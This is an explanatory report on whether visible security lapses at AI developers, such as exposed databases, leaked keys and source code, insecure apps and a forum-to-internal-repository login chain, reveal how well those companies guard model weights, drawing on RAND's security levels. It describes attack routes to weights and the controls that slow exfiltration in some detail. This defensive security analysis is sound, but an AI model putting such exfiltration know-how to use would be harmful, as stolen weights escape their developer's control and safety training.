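# Do security lapses in AI companies' apps and databases show how well they protect model weights?

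## What does protecting model weights involve, and what is an application-layer lapse?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so the companies that build the most capable models have strong reasons to guard them. Outsiders can see very little of how companies do this, but they can see how well a company secures its website, apps and published code. When they find a lapse, as when the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet in January 2025, commentators often conclude that the same company would fail to protect its weights. Whether that follows depends on where the weights are stored and how the fault in the public system relates to them.

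### What a thief gains

California law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. Training makes these adjustments repeatedly, using enormous quantities of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report is also the source of the scale that people in the field now use to discuss weight security. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

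Theft also undermines the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they watch for customers who misuse them. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the highest level of weight security, pointed out in *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training. The developer also loses any control over who uses the model and for what.

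All this applies only to weights that a developer keeps private. Some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish their weights, and there is no point in guarding copies of a file that anyone can download. For these companies, the question applies only to models they have not released.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can therefore lose valuable source code without losing any weights.

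### Where the copies sit

Developers hold many copies of a model's weights, in several places. RAND considered five environments that need protection:

- the clusters of machines that train the model
- the research environment, where staff study and modify trained models
- the servers that run the model for the company's own employees
- the servers that run it for the public
- the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves

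An inference server is a machine that holds a copy of the weights and runs the model to answer users. Inference servers for a public product must stay reachable at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Developers rent many of the machines in all these environments from cloud companies.

Weights also end up in copies that nobody planned. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages, and teams make backups. A researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it, and the security team may never learn that it exists. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably scale that back. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to keep a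 secure register of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model.

The computers, storage and networks on which a developer trains, tests and keeps its models make up its research infrastructure.

### The application layer and its lapses

The application layer consists of the systems that serve users and the public: websites, phone apps, the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses to reach the model, the databases that log conversations, and published code. When a user types a question, the application layer passes it to an inference server and returns the answer. The user only sends and receives text and never has direct access to the weights.

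A lapse is an avoidable security fault that outsiders can see. The relevant lapses come in three kinds, none of them unique to AI companies.

A database is **exposed** when someone connects it to the internet without a password or grants wider access than intended. RAND cites a case where attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases and held them to ransom. The owners had all made the same configuration mistake.

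**Leaked credentials or code.** A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. Programmers sometimes write credentials into their code and then publish the code. RAND reports one count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers saved to GitHub, a code-sharing site, contained unprotected secrets. Companies also accidentally publish private source code.

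**Insecure apps** may send users' data over an unencrypted connection, or contain a key that anyone who takes the app apart can read. According to another count in the same report, tens of thousands of apps in Google's Play Store contained easily accessible secrets of this sort.

### How someone might steal weights

RAND drew its account of weight theft from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are unauthorised physical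 access, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted employees) and a group that includes wiretaps and the capture of stray signals from equipment.

Two of the 38 vectors on this list, exposed credentials and incorrect configuration, match common lapses. The popular inference therefore has some basis, since thieves do use faults of this type. Yet 18 of the 38 vectors fall under physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the interception group, and someone who finds an open chat database learns almost nothing about how a company screens new staff or who can enter its data centre. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer with a secure website could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

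Attackers also differ in capability. RAND sorts them into five operational capacities and defines a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse both scales, which are listed below.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
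| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state help |
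| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The attackers' budget grows a millionfold from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers or most of their attempts, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach for the time being. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are now roughly at SL3.

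### What the levels require

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, which is a set of controls that a system at that level would probably need. Much of SL2 would be familiar to the security team of any well-run web company, including prompt software updates, hardware keys for logging in to sensitive systems, outside testers who try to break in, and rewards for people who report flaws. RAND describes the level as good practice applied everywhere. A few controls are specific to the weights. The developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them, and either prevents stray copies or regularly searches its network for such copies.

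At SL3, even the researchers who work with a model every day can reach its weights only through restricted interfaces. In one arrangement that RAND suggests, a researcher may run any program on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advises a wide margin because a thief could compress the weights or find a fraction of them useful. A tenth of the file would still take 28 years. No more than 20 people may have the power to copy the weights, and each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive.

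SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, and limited-bandwidth cables cap how much data can leave it, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections. Phones and laptops are not allowed near it. The developer also maintains four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies similar ideas to the machines that run models for users, with strict partitions and one-way data links. Its design has limited connectivity and fixed software, which suit national security work or emergency response better than a consumer chatbot.

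An ordinary website has no counterpart to these measures, because its purpose is to send data to strangers. A missing password or a forgotten key is a failure of the basic security practices that SL2 requires, so it is much better evidence about whether a developer has reached that level than about whether it has installed bandwidth-limited cables.

The scale itself is approximate. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any estimate of a developer's level is therefore somewhat uncertain, even with full knowledge of its defences.

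### Two ways a lapse could be evidence

Knowing about a developer's lapses improves a guess about its security level only if developers who protect their weights poorly have more lapses, or worse ones, than developers who protect them well. If both groups left databases open equally often, an open database would be bad for the users whose conversations it held, but it would give no information about how well the developer protects its weights.

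A lapse can be direct evidence of how well a company protects its weights if it lies on a route to them. RAND's test for scoring attacks is useful here. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker nearer to the weights, even when further steps remain. A flaw that lets an outsider run code on a company device with no useful permissions does not count unless the attacker can use that device to get closer to the weights. By this standard, a published key that opens a store of old checkpoints is direct evidence of weak protection, while one that opens only the marketing site is not. Deciding such a case requires knowing what the credential opened and which systems the exposed machine could reach.

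A lapse can also be indirect evidence, because it shows how the organisation behaves. A database stays open only if someone misconfigures it and nobody checks it. A finding from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues makes this reading plausible. Their experts rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as usable by attackers at every level of capacity, including amateurs, mainly because such attacks succeed through the defender's human and process failures. The experts were assessing the theft of techniques, which are spread across many people and devices, so the finding only partly applies to weights. Still, a lapse far from the weights matters if the same people run the research infrastructure with the same habits, though it matters much less if a separate team guards the weights under stricter rules.

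After a lapse, a company can answer the direct argument by showing that the exposed system had no connection to its weights. Its security habits may still be careless, though, and evidence about those has to come from how it runs its other systems.

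## Which lapses are cited, and what did each expose?

The best-known lapses at AI developers involve DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. They exposed chat logs, unpublished drafts and source code, and the one at xAI let outsiders use unreleased models. No one has shown that any of these lapses offered a way to reach private weights, although the people who found them did not always look for one. A token leaked from a company that has not been publicly named came much closer to exposing weights, because it gave access to about 1,000 private models.

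### Open databases and file stores

After DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous in January 2025, Wiz examined the security of its internet-facing systems. Wiz found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which led to harmless things such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation. It then looked for open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections, beyond the two that websites normally use. Two of the addresses also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000, which led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use to store logs. Wiz found the database "within minutes", and it required no password.

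Anyone who reached the database could type commands into it from a browser. The researchers requested a list of its tables, one of which held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text, API keys (credentials that let one program use another), directory structures and references to internal services. Wiz described the access as full control over the database.

It is unclear how long the database was open. Its oldest log entries dated from 6 January, and the researchers published their findings on 29 January. According to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*, DeepSeek closed the database within hours of the warning. The company did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

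Wiz did not mention weights among the exposed data, but it warned that an attacker might have been able to gain further privileges inside DeepSeek's systems. Under some configurations, it said, a single database command would have returned passwords and other files from the server. The researchers did not try this, for ethical reasons, and did not report what the exposed keys gave access to. The lapse exposed DeepSeek's user data, but it is unclear whether it also gave access to other machines. The answer matters little for R1, because its weights were already public.

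Anthropic's open file store, which came to light in March 2026, was a milder case. The company prepared its web pages in a content management system from an outside supplier. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so for many drafts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Anyone with some technical knowledge could request the files without logging in.

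Nolan's magazine asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. Pauwels found nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published. Many were discarded images, banners and logos. The others included a draft announcement of a model that Anthropic called the most capable it had trained, and details of an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies. Nolan does not say how long the files had been accessible. Anthropic closed the store the day the magazine contacted the company.

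The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the drafts "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". Outsiders cannot fully check that statement, but it fits the reported files, which are what one would expect to find in a website tool. Nothing in them points to a machine that holds weights. The lapse did reveal the existence of an unreleased model, which the company had presumably wanted to announce itself.

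The largest recent exposure by volume involved 302.ai, a service that resells access to AI models. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the company had left cloud storage open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) put the total at 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gave a slightly higher file count. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. The lapse was serious for the people whose chats were exposed, but a reseller's lapse does not show how well model developers guard their weights.

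### Published keys and source code

A member of xAI's technical staff published a project on GitHub that contained a working API key for the company's models. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, scans GitHub continuously, and its system sent the employee an automated alert on 2 March 2025. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys later noticed the key and wrote about it on LinkedIn, which led GitGuardian to look more closely. The key still worked on 30 April, almost two months after the alert.

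GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (fine-tuned models are ones trained further for a particular purpose). Some were unreleased or experimental versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that others had names such as "grok-spacex-2024-11-04" and appeared to have been trained on data from Elon Musk's other companies.

xAI's response was slow and then oddly formal. When GitGuardian contacted the security team directly on 30 April, the team told it to file a report through the company's reward programme for people who find flaws. A few hours later the project disappeared from GitHub. Removing a key from view does not disable it, and Krebs on Security does not say whether xAI also cancelled the key. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

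This lapse came closer to the models than an exposed chat log does, because a stranger could have used systems that xAI had not released. But the key gave only the kind of access a paying customer has, and the weights stayed on xAI's servers. An attacker might have tried to reconstruct a model from its answers, though that is far harder than copying a file. GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, suggested that an attacker could also have tampered with the models or planted code in the supply chain. Krebs on Security reports no evidence that anyone did either, and the published description of the key does not explain how it would have allowed such changes.

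The two-month delay reveals more about xAI's habits than the original mistake, which is common. A company that manages its keys well limits the damage by making them expire automatically or by searching for exposed ones itself. Caturegli similarly blamed weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring.

Anthropic's second lapse of March 2026 became public on 31 March, five days after the report on its file store. It exposed the source code of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Programmers install the tool from NPM, a public registry of software packages. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, a routine update included a debugging file that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The file pointed to an archive in the company's cloud storage that contained the full source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan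 Shou quickly spotted the file, and within hours other people had copied the code to GitHub and begun to analyse it.

By then, it mattered little how long the archive stayed open. Competitors could see how the product worked, which features Anthropic had built but not released, and internal data on its models' performance. Anthropic said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

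That reply does not mention weights, but *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak did not expose them. The code belonged to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and sets limits on what it does. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, worried that the code might reveal undocumented interfaces and internal processes, from which a sophisticated attacker could learn how Anthropic deploys its models. That knowledge could help someone plan an attack, but they would still have to gain access to the systems.

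Paz also told Nolan that large companies usually require several checks before they release code, and that Anthropic seemed to lack such a process. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards. If so, those safeguards failed to stop the company from publishing half a million lines of private code. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025, along with details of how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, before the company withdrew that version. Two similar leaks from the same product, 13 months apart, are better evidence of a weak release process than either would be alone. They are much weaker evidence about the people and controls that guard the weights, unless those depend on the same process.

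In most of these cases, nobody has shown that a hostile outsider exploited the lapse, but one did at Together AI, which runs other developers' models for its customers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how an AI coding agent pushed a credential to a public repository in 2026. An outsider used it to download samples of the prompts that customers had sent to three Chinese models in June and July, then searched the prompts for secrets and tested the ones they found. The outsider stole customers' text rather than model weights, but the leaked credential led them to others because people paste passwords and keys into their prompts.

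### Insecure apps

By early February 2025, DeepSeek's iPhone app had topped Apple's download chart for more than a week. NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for phone apps, ran the app on real devices and inspected its code and the data it sent. NowSecure found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an iPhone protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device data without encryption, including the phone's language and details of its operating system. Anyone able to watch the network could read this data, and an attacker with enough control of the network could alter it.

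The app also encrypted some data badly. It used Triple DES, an obsolete method, and the developers had written the key into the app itself, which Krebs on Security (2025) also reported. In NowSecure's published example, the key protected a user ID that the app had generated. The testers also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache on the phone, although an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone in hand to do the same.

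NowSecure urged companies and government agencies to remove DeepSeek's app and warned in its summary that prompts could be exposed. Its technical findings are narrower. In the list of addresses that the app contacted, those for the chat begin with "https", meaning the connection is encrypted. The two unencrypted addresses handled device registration. DeepSeek had not fixed the faults when NowSecure published the findings on 6 February, and NowSecure reports no reply from the company.

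These faults are on the user's phone and in the connection between the phone and the servers, so none of them leads towards the weights. Someone who exploited all of them would learn a good deal about DeepSeek's users but nothing about where the company keeps its unreleased models.

OpenAI had made a comparable mistake the year before. The developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito wondered why the ChatGPT app for Mac did not use Apple's sandbox, which keeps other programs from reading an app's data, then checked where the app stored its data and found users' conversations in plain text. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) recounts that Pereira Vieito wrote a small program, ChatGPTStealer, to show how easily other software could load the chats. A journalist who tried it could read them too. The security company Bitdefender noted that malware on the same computer could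 also have read them.

OpenAI fixed the app in early July 2024. According to Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats*, the company first dismissed Pereira Vieito's report and acted only after the press took up the story. The official record of the flaw, *Vulnerabilidad en OpenAI ChatGPT (CVE-2024-40594)* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), covers versions from before 5 July and rates the severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. It gives no date for when the flaw first appeared. Like the fault in DeepSeek's app, this one did not involve model weights.

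The OpenAI and DeepSeek apps had similar lapses. Each developer gave up a protection that Apple builds into its systems, which left users' data easier to read. OpenAI's app exposed more sensitive material because it left whole conversations readable. DeepSeek's flaw was open to more attackers because they could exploit it from the network, without first getting a program onto the user's device. Anyone who takes the DeepSeek app as a sign of poorly guarded weights would have to draw a similar conclusion about OpenAI.

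Later OpenAI products have had similar faults. Within days of the October 2025 launch of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, Pete Johnson discovered that it stored login tokens unencrypted in a file that other programs on a Mac could read. A login token proves that a user has already signed in, so a thief can often use it in place of a password. Major browsers such as Chrome encrypt these tokens, Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Atlas Stores OAuth Tokens Unencrypted* notes. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe a separate bug that let them control a user's tabs, watch the user's browsing live and capture login tokens for any site. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports a flaw in OpenAI's programming tool that could have exposed users' GitHub accounts. In all three cases the tokens opened the users' own accounts, so they would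 matter for weight security mainly if a user worked for an AI developer.

### How common are leaked credentials?

These cases came to light because a researcher or journalist looked at one company, usually a famous one, so they cannot show how common such lapses are. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, comes closer because it applied one method to a whole list of companies. Wiz searched GitHub for credentials leaked by each company in the Forbes AI 50, a ranking of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic.

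Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need them. It began with the hypothesis that any AI company with enough code on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets", but acknowledged that the results did not confirm this for every company.

The search went much further than an ordinary scan of a company's public code. GitHub keeps earlier versions of every project, so a key that a programmer has deleted may still be readable in the project's history. The researchers searched those histories, deleted forks (copies of a project), the logs of automated jobs, and the short snippets of code that people post separately from their projects. They also searched the personal accounts of employees and contributors, whom they identified from follower lists, profile names, records of who had contributed code, and matching accounts on other sites. They looked for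 the keys of newer AI services too, which standard scanners often miss.

Wiz reported that 65% of the companies had leaked verified secrets, but accounts differ on which companies the percentage covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* and the introduction to Wiz's report both give it as a share of 50 firms. In the findings, however, Wiz says that it scanned the list "minus the few without a GitHub presence". The smaller group fits the figure better, because 65% of 50 would be 32.5 companies, while 30 out of 46, 31 out of 48 and 32 out of 49 all round to 65%. Any of those counts would mean that between 60% and 64% of the full list had leaks that Wiz could find, so the choice of denominator changes the result only slightly. Companies without a GitHub presence had nothing to scan, so they can't be counted as having passed.

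The amount of public code a company had did not determine whether it leaked secrets. Wiz found a secret from one company that had no public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code) and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation. The secret was presumably in somebody's personal account. Wiz found nothing from another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members, and thinks that company probably manages its secrets well. That is plausible, but with only one example, luck could also explain it.

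Almost half of the researchers' warnings either failed to reach the company or received no response, and many firms had no official channel for such reports. But LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had published keys that could be used to manage its account on its own monitoring service. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had left a high-tier key for its own service in a plain configuration file.

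The 65% figure counts any verified secret, regardless of what it gave access to, and a fault that most companies on the list share does little to distinguish them. What a leaked credential gives access to matters far more. In a deleted fork, Wiz found a token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company on the list that did not agree to be named. Wiz also found that employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service developers use to track training, had exposed the training data of many private models.

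A model on Hugging Face normally includes its weight files, and anyone with permission to read a private model there can download them. The token therefore very probably gave direct access to weights, which makes it stronger evidence than anything in the better-known cases. Its practical importance is harder to judge, because companies often keep many small experiments and variants of other people's models on the site. Wiz does not say how valuable these models were, how long the token had been exposed or whether anyone else had used it. Wiz lists the case among those that companies acknowledged and dealt with promptly.

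The table below lists the main cases by date. In its last column, "none shown" means that no published finding describes weights or a way to reach them, though such a way may still have existed.

| Lapse | What outsiders could reach | How long | Response | Weights or a way to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac, July 2024 | Users' conversations, through any program on the same computer | Start unknown; ended with an update in July 2024 | Reportedly dismissed the report at first, then fixed the app | None shown |
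| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats and API keys; full control of the database | Unknown; the oldest logs dated from 6 January | Closed it within hours; no comment | None shown; nobody tested whether the server or the keys led further |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app, February 2025 | Unencrypted device data; a user ID behind an extractable key; login details on an unlocked phone | Unknown; still unfixed on 6 February | No reply reported | None shown |
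| xAI's key on GitHub, March to April 2025 | Queries to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models | About two months | Project gone within hours of the direct warning; no comment | Use of the models, but no way to copy weights shown |
| Hugging Face token of an unnamed company, November 2025 | About 1,000 private models | Unknown | Prompt, according to the finders | Very probably a direct route to weights, of unknown value |
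| Anthropic's file store, March 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft about an unreleased model | Unknown | Closed it the same day; blamed human error and said no AI systems were involved | None shown |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | About 500,000 lines of source code | Unknown; copies spread within hours | Blamed a packaging error; said no customer data or credentials were involved | No weights; the code may describe internal interfaces |

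## Can a fault in a product lead to the weights?

A fault in a product can lead to the weights only if the product shares something with the systems that hold them, such as a login, a code repository or a machine. Developers try to limit these connections. An intruder who entered OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 reportedly never reached the systems where the company builds its models. But in July 2026, three researchers started from OpenAI's public help forum and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. They stopped there on purpose, so it is unclear how much further they could have gone with the same access.

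### The case for separation

The people who upload drafts to a company's website probably don't help run its training clusters. A developer can also put the website and the clusters on separate networks, so that the website's machines cannot connect to the clusters, and require separate accounts, so that a password stolen from one doesn't work on the other. If the separation is complete, taking over the website brings an attacker no closer to the weights. Anthropic made roughly this argument about its open file store when it said that the mistake had not involved its core infrastructure.

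The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is consistent with this. According to Fortune (2024), summarising a New York Times report, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) traces the story to two people who spoke anonymously to the newspaper. Executives did not inform the authorities either, because the intruder had not reached the systems that host the company's AI. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI believed the intruder was a single person with no ties to a foreign power.

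This is only moderate support for separation. The account of where the intruder stopped comes from inside the company, and no outsider has publicly confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the intruder tried to go further. Someone who only wanted to read staff messages would have left the weights alone even if they had been accessible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, warned that the intelligence services of countries such as China might be able to get into its systems. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons it says were unrelated to that warning.

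Separation also takes deliberate work, and not every company has done it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a five-level scale for protecting AI techniques, in which dividing the network into segments first appears at the third level. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary business security. If the same order holds for weights, a company that has only reached the second level may have a fairly open internal network. A fault in one of its products would then matter more than the same fault at a company with a more strongly segmented network.

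### Controls around the weights themselves

A developer can also make the weights hard to steal for someone who has already reached the systems that hold them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections for its model Claude Opus 4 that it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls meant to work at every stage of an attack, from the first entry through movement between systems to the removal of the weights. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

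One of these controls is two-party authorisation, which means nobody can access the weights without a second person's approval. A thief who steals one engineer's password would still have to deceive or recruit another employee. Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on staff computers, which makes it harder for an intruder to install tools. It has also tightened its procedures for changing its systems. It describes these measures as good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations.

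Anthropic also limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the environments where the weights are kept, and it identifies this control as more specific to weights. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) explains that the limit is meant to stop anyone from stealing a complete set of weights.

The control works because weights are so much larger than almost anything else an intruder might want. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a file size nor a cap, so suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and that the developer caps data leaving the environment at one megabyte per second. Transferring the weights would then take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The table compares this with smaller thefts, and with an uncapped connection of ten gigabits per second, which is common in data centres.

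| What the thief takes | Assumed size | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time with no cap, at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row of a chat database | 2 kilobytes | 2 milliseconds | Under a hundredth of a millisecond |
| 500,000 lines of source code | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds | 16 milliseconds |
| A million rows of a chat database | 2 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| The weights of a smaller model | 300 gigabytes | 3.5 days | 4 minutes |
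| The weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 13 minutes |

The last column shows that size alone is little protection, since a terabyte can leave over a fast connection in minutes. With the cap, the security team has more than a week to notice that a machine is sending out data at its limit day and night. A careful thief might use only one percent of the allowance to blend in with normal traffic, but the theft would then take more than three years. The cap does almost nothing to protect the database row or the source code, which would be copied out before anyone could react.

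A thief could shorten these times by sending parts of the file through several exits at once, so the cap has to limit the total leaving the environment by all routes. The cap also applies only to networks, so it would not stop an employee who walked out with a disk. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and noted in its report on the standard that it might change the measures as it learned more.

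Anthropic's two lapses of March 2026 came ten months after it announced these controls. If the announcement was accurate and the controls were still in place, Anthropic was guarding its weights with more than 100 measures when it accidentally published half a million lines of code. The file store and the packaging mistake involved neither two-party authorisation nor the egress limits, so they don't show whether those controls work.

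### How one login connected a forum to internal code

The clearest evidence against relying on separation comes from Hacktron, a small security firm that began looking for flaws at leading AI companies in 2026. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini describe how they combined two flaws, only one of which was in OpenAI's own systems.

The first flaw was in OpenAI's public help forum. The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used discussion program, and Discourse's maker hosts it. Discourse uses third-party software to process uploaded images, and one of those components was out of date and had a serious flaw. The researchers started studying the upload process on 23 July 2026 and had control of the forum early on 25 July.

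Taking over a help forum would normally cause little more than embarrassment, but a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on system made this takeover more serious. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers had suspected from the start that this login might give access to more than the forum. The weakness let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to it, including some OpenAI employees, along with their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

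Employees had connected their Codex accounts to the company's private code on GitHub. To prove they had access, the researchers used one employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before accepting. The request appeared in OpenAI's main internal repository, which holds the code for many projects. The researchers say they chose this method to avoid learning anything sensitive. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July, roughly ten hours after taking over the forum.

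They had already reported the problem to OpenAI that morning. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report and later paid them $6,500. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI was paying only for the flaw in its own systems, not for what the researchers had done to Discourse. Its reward programme explicitly excluded the forum, which is reasonable because another company hosts it and OpenAI may have no right to invite strangers to attack it. But the exclusion meant that the programme didn't cover a website that could be used to get into OpenAI employees' accounts.

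Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that the login was the decisive fault, because without it the researchers would have controlled only a forum. They could also have started from any other service that used the same login in the same way. Trent recommends that an account on a community site never give access to employees' work tools.

#### How close did the researchers come to the weights?

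Nothing in Hacktron's account indicates that the researchers reached a machine that held weights. They showed that they could propose a change to internal code. They also believed they could have used the hijacked accounts to reach other services that employees had connected, including Slack and email, but they called this access theoretical because they did not try it.

Even so, this intrusion came much closer to the weights than access to an open chat database does. Access to an AI developer's internal code very probably counts as a successful attack by RAND's standard, because it brings the attacker nearer to the weights. A hostile intruder could have read the code to learn how OpenAI's systems fit together and searched it for credentials. Employees' messages, if the intruder could read them, might have shown who had access to the weights. If OpenAI had two-party authorisation and egress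 limits like those Anthropic describes, the intruder would still have had to get past them.

A shared login can defeat several barriers at once. If an intruder has to pass four independent barriers to reach the weights, and each stops three attempts out of four, one attempt in 256 gets through. If a single login opens three of them, the intruder in effect faces only two barriers, and one attempt in 16 gets through. The numbers are invented, but they show why counting a company's controls can be misleading when several depend on the same account.

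The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help write the code that exploited the forum. According to Trent, an older version had struggled for several sessions, while a new one produced a working exploit in about three hours. Hacktron's wider campaign against the same image software, which also covered products such as Slack and Shopify, cost less than $3,000 in model fees. That is within the $10,000 that RAND allows an attacker at SL2, but it leaves out the researchers' time, and RAND's attacker at that level is one person rather than three experienced specialists. As models get better at this work, attackers will be able to link small faults more cheaply, and separation that once relied on attackers running out of patience will be less effective.

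No one would have predicted any of this from OpenAI's visible lapses. The weakness in the login was invisible until someone controlled the forum and tried it. It had no connection to the plain-text chats in the ChatGPT app for Mac, which anyone with the app could discover.

### Other links between products and weights

Even a developer with a sound login system cannot completely separate its products from its weights. A newly trained model has to be moved from the research environment to the machines that serve the public, so some account or program must be able to read the weights and transfer them. An attacker who controls that account or program can get the weights without breaking into the training cluster.

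Code repositories also connect products to the weights. Engineers store the programs that handle the weights in a repository and later run them on machines that can read the weights. An intruder who slipped a malicious change into that code could use the company's own systems to reach the weights. Code review is the main protection against this, which is one reason strict procedures for approving changes belong among the controls for weights, as they do at Anthropic. Hacktron showed with its pull request that an outsider could submit a change under an employee's name, but it did not test whether reviewers would have caught a harmful one.

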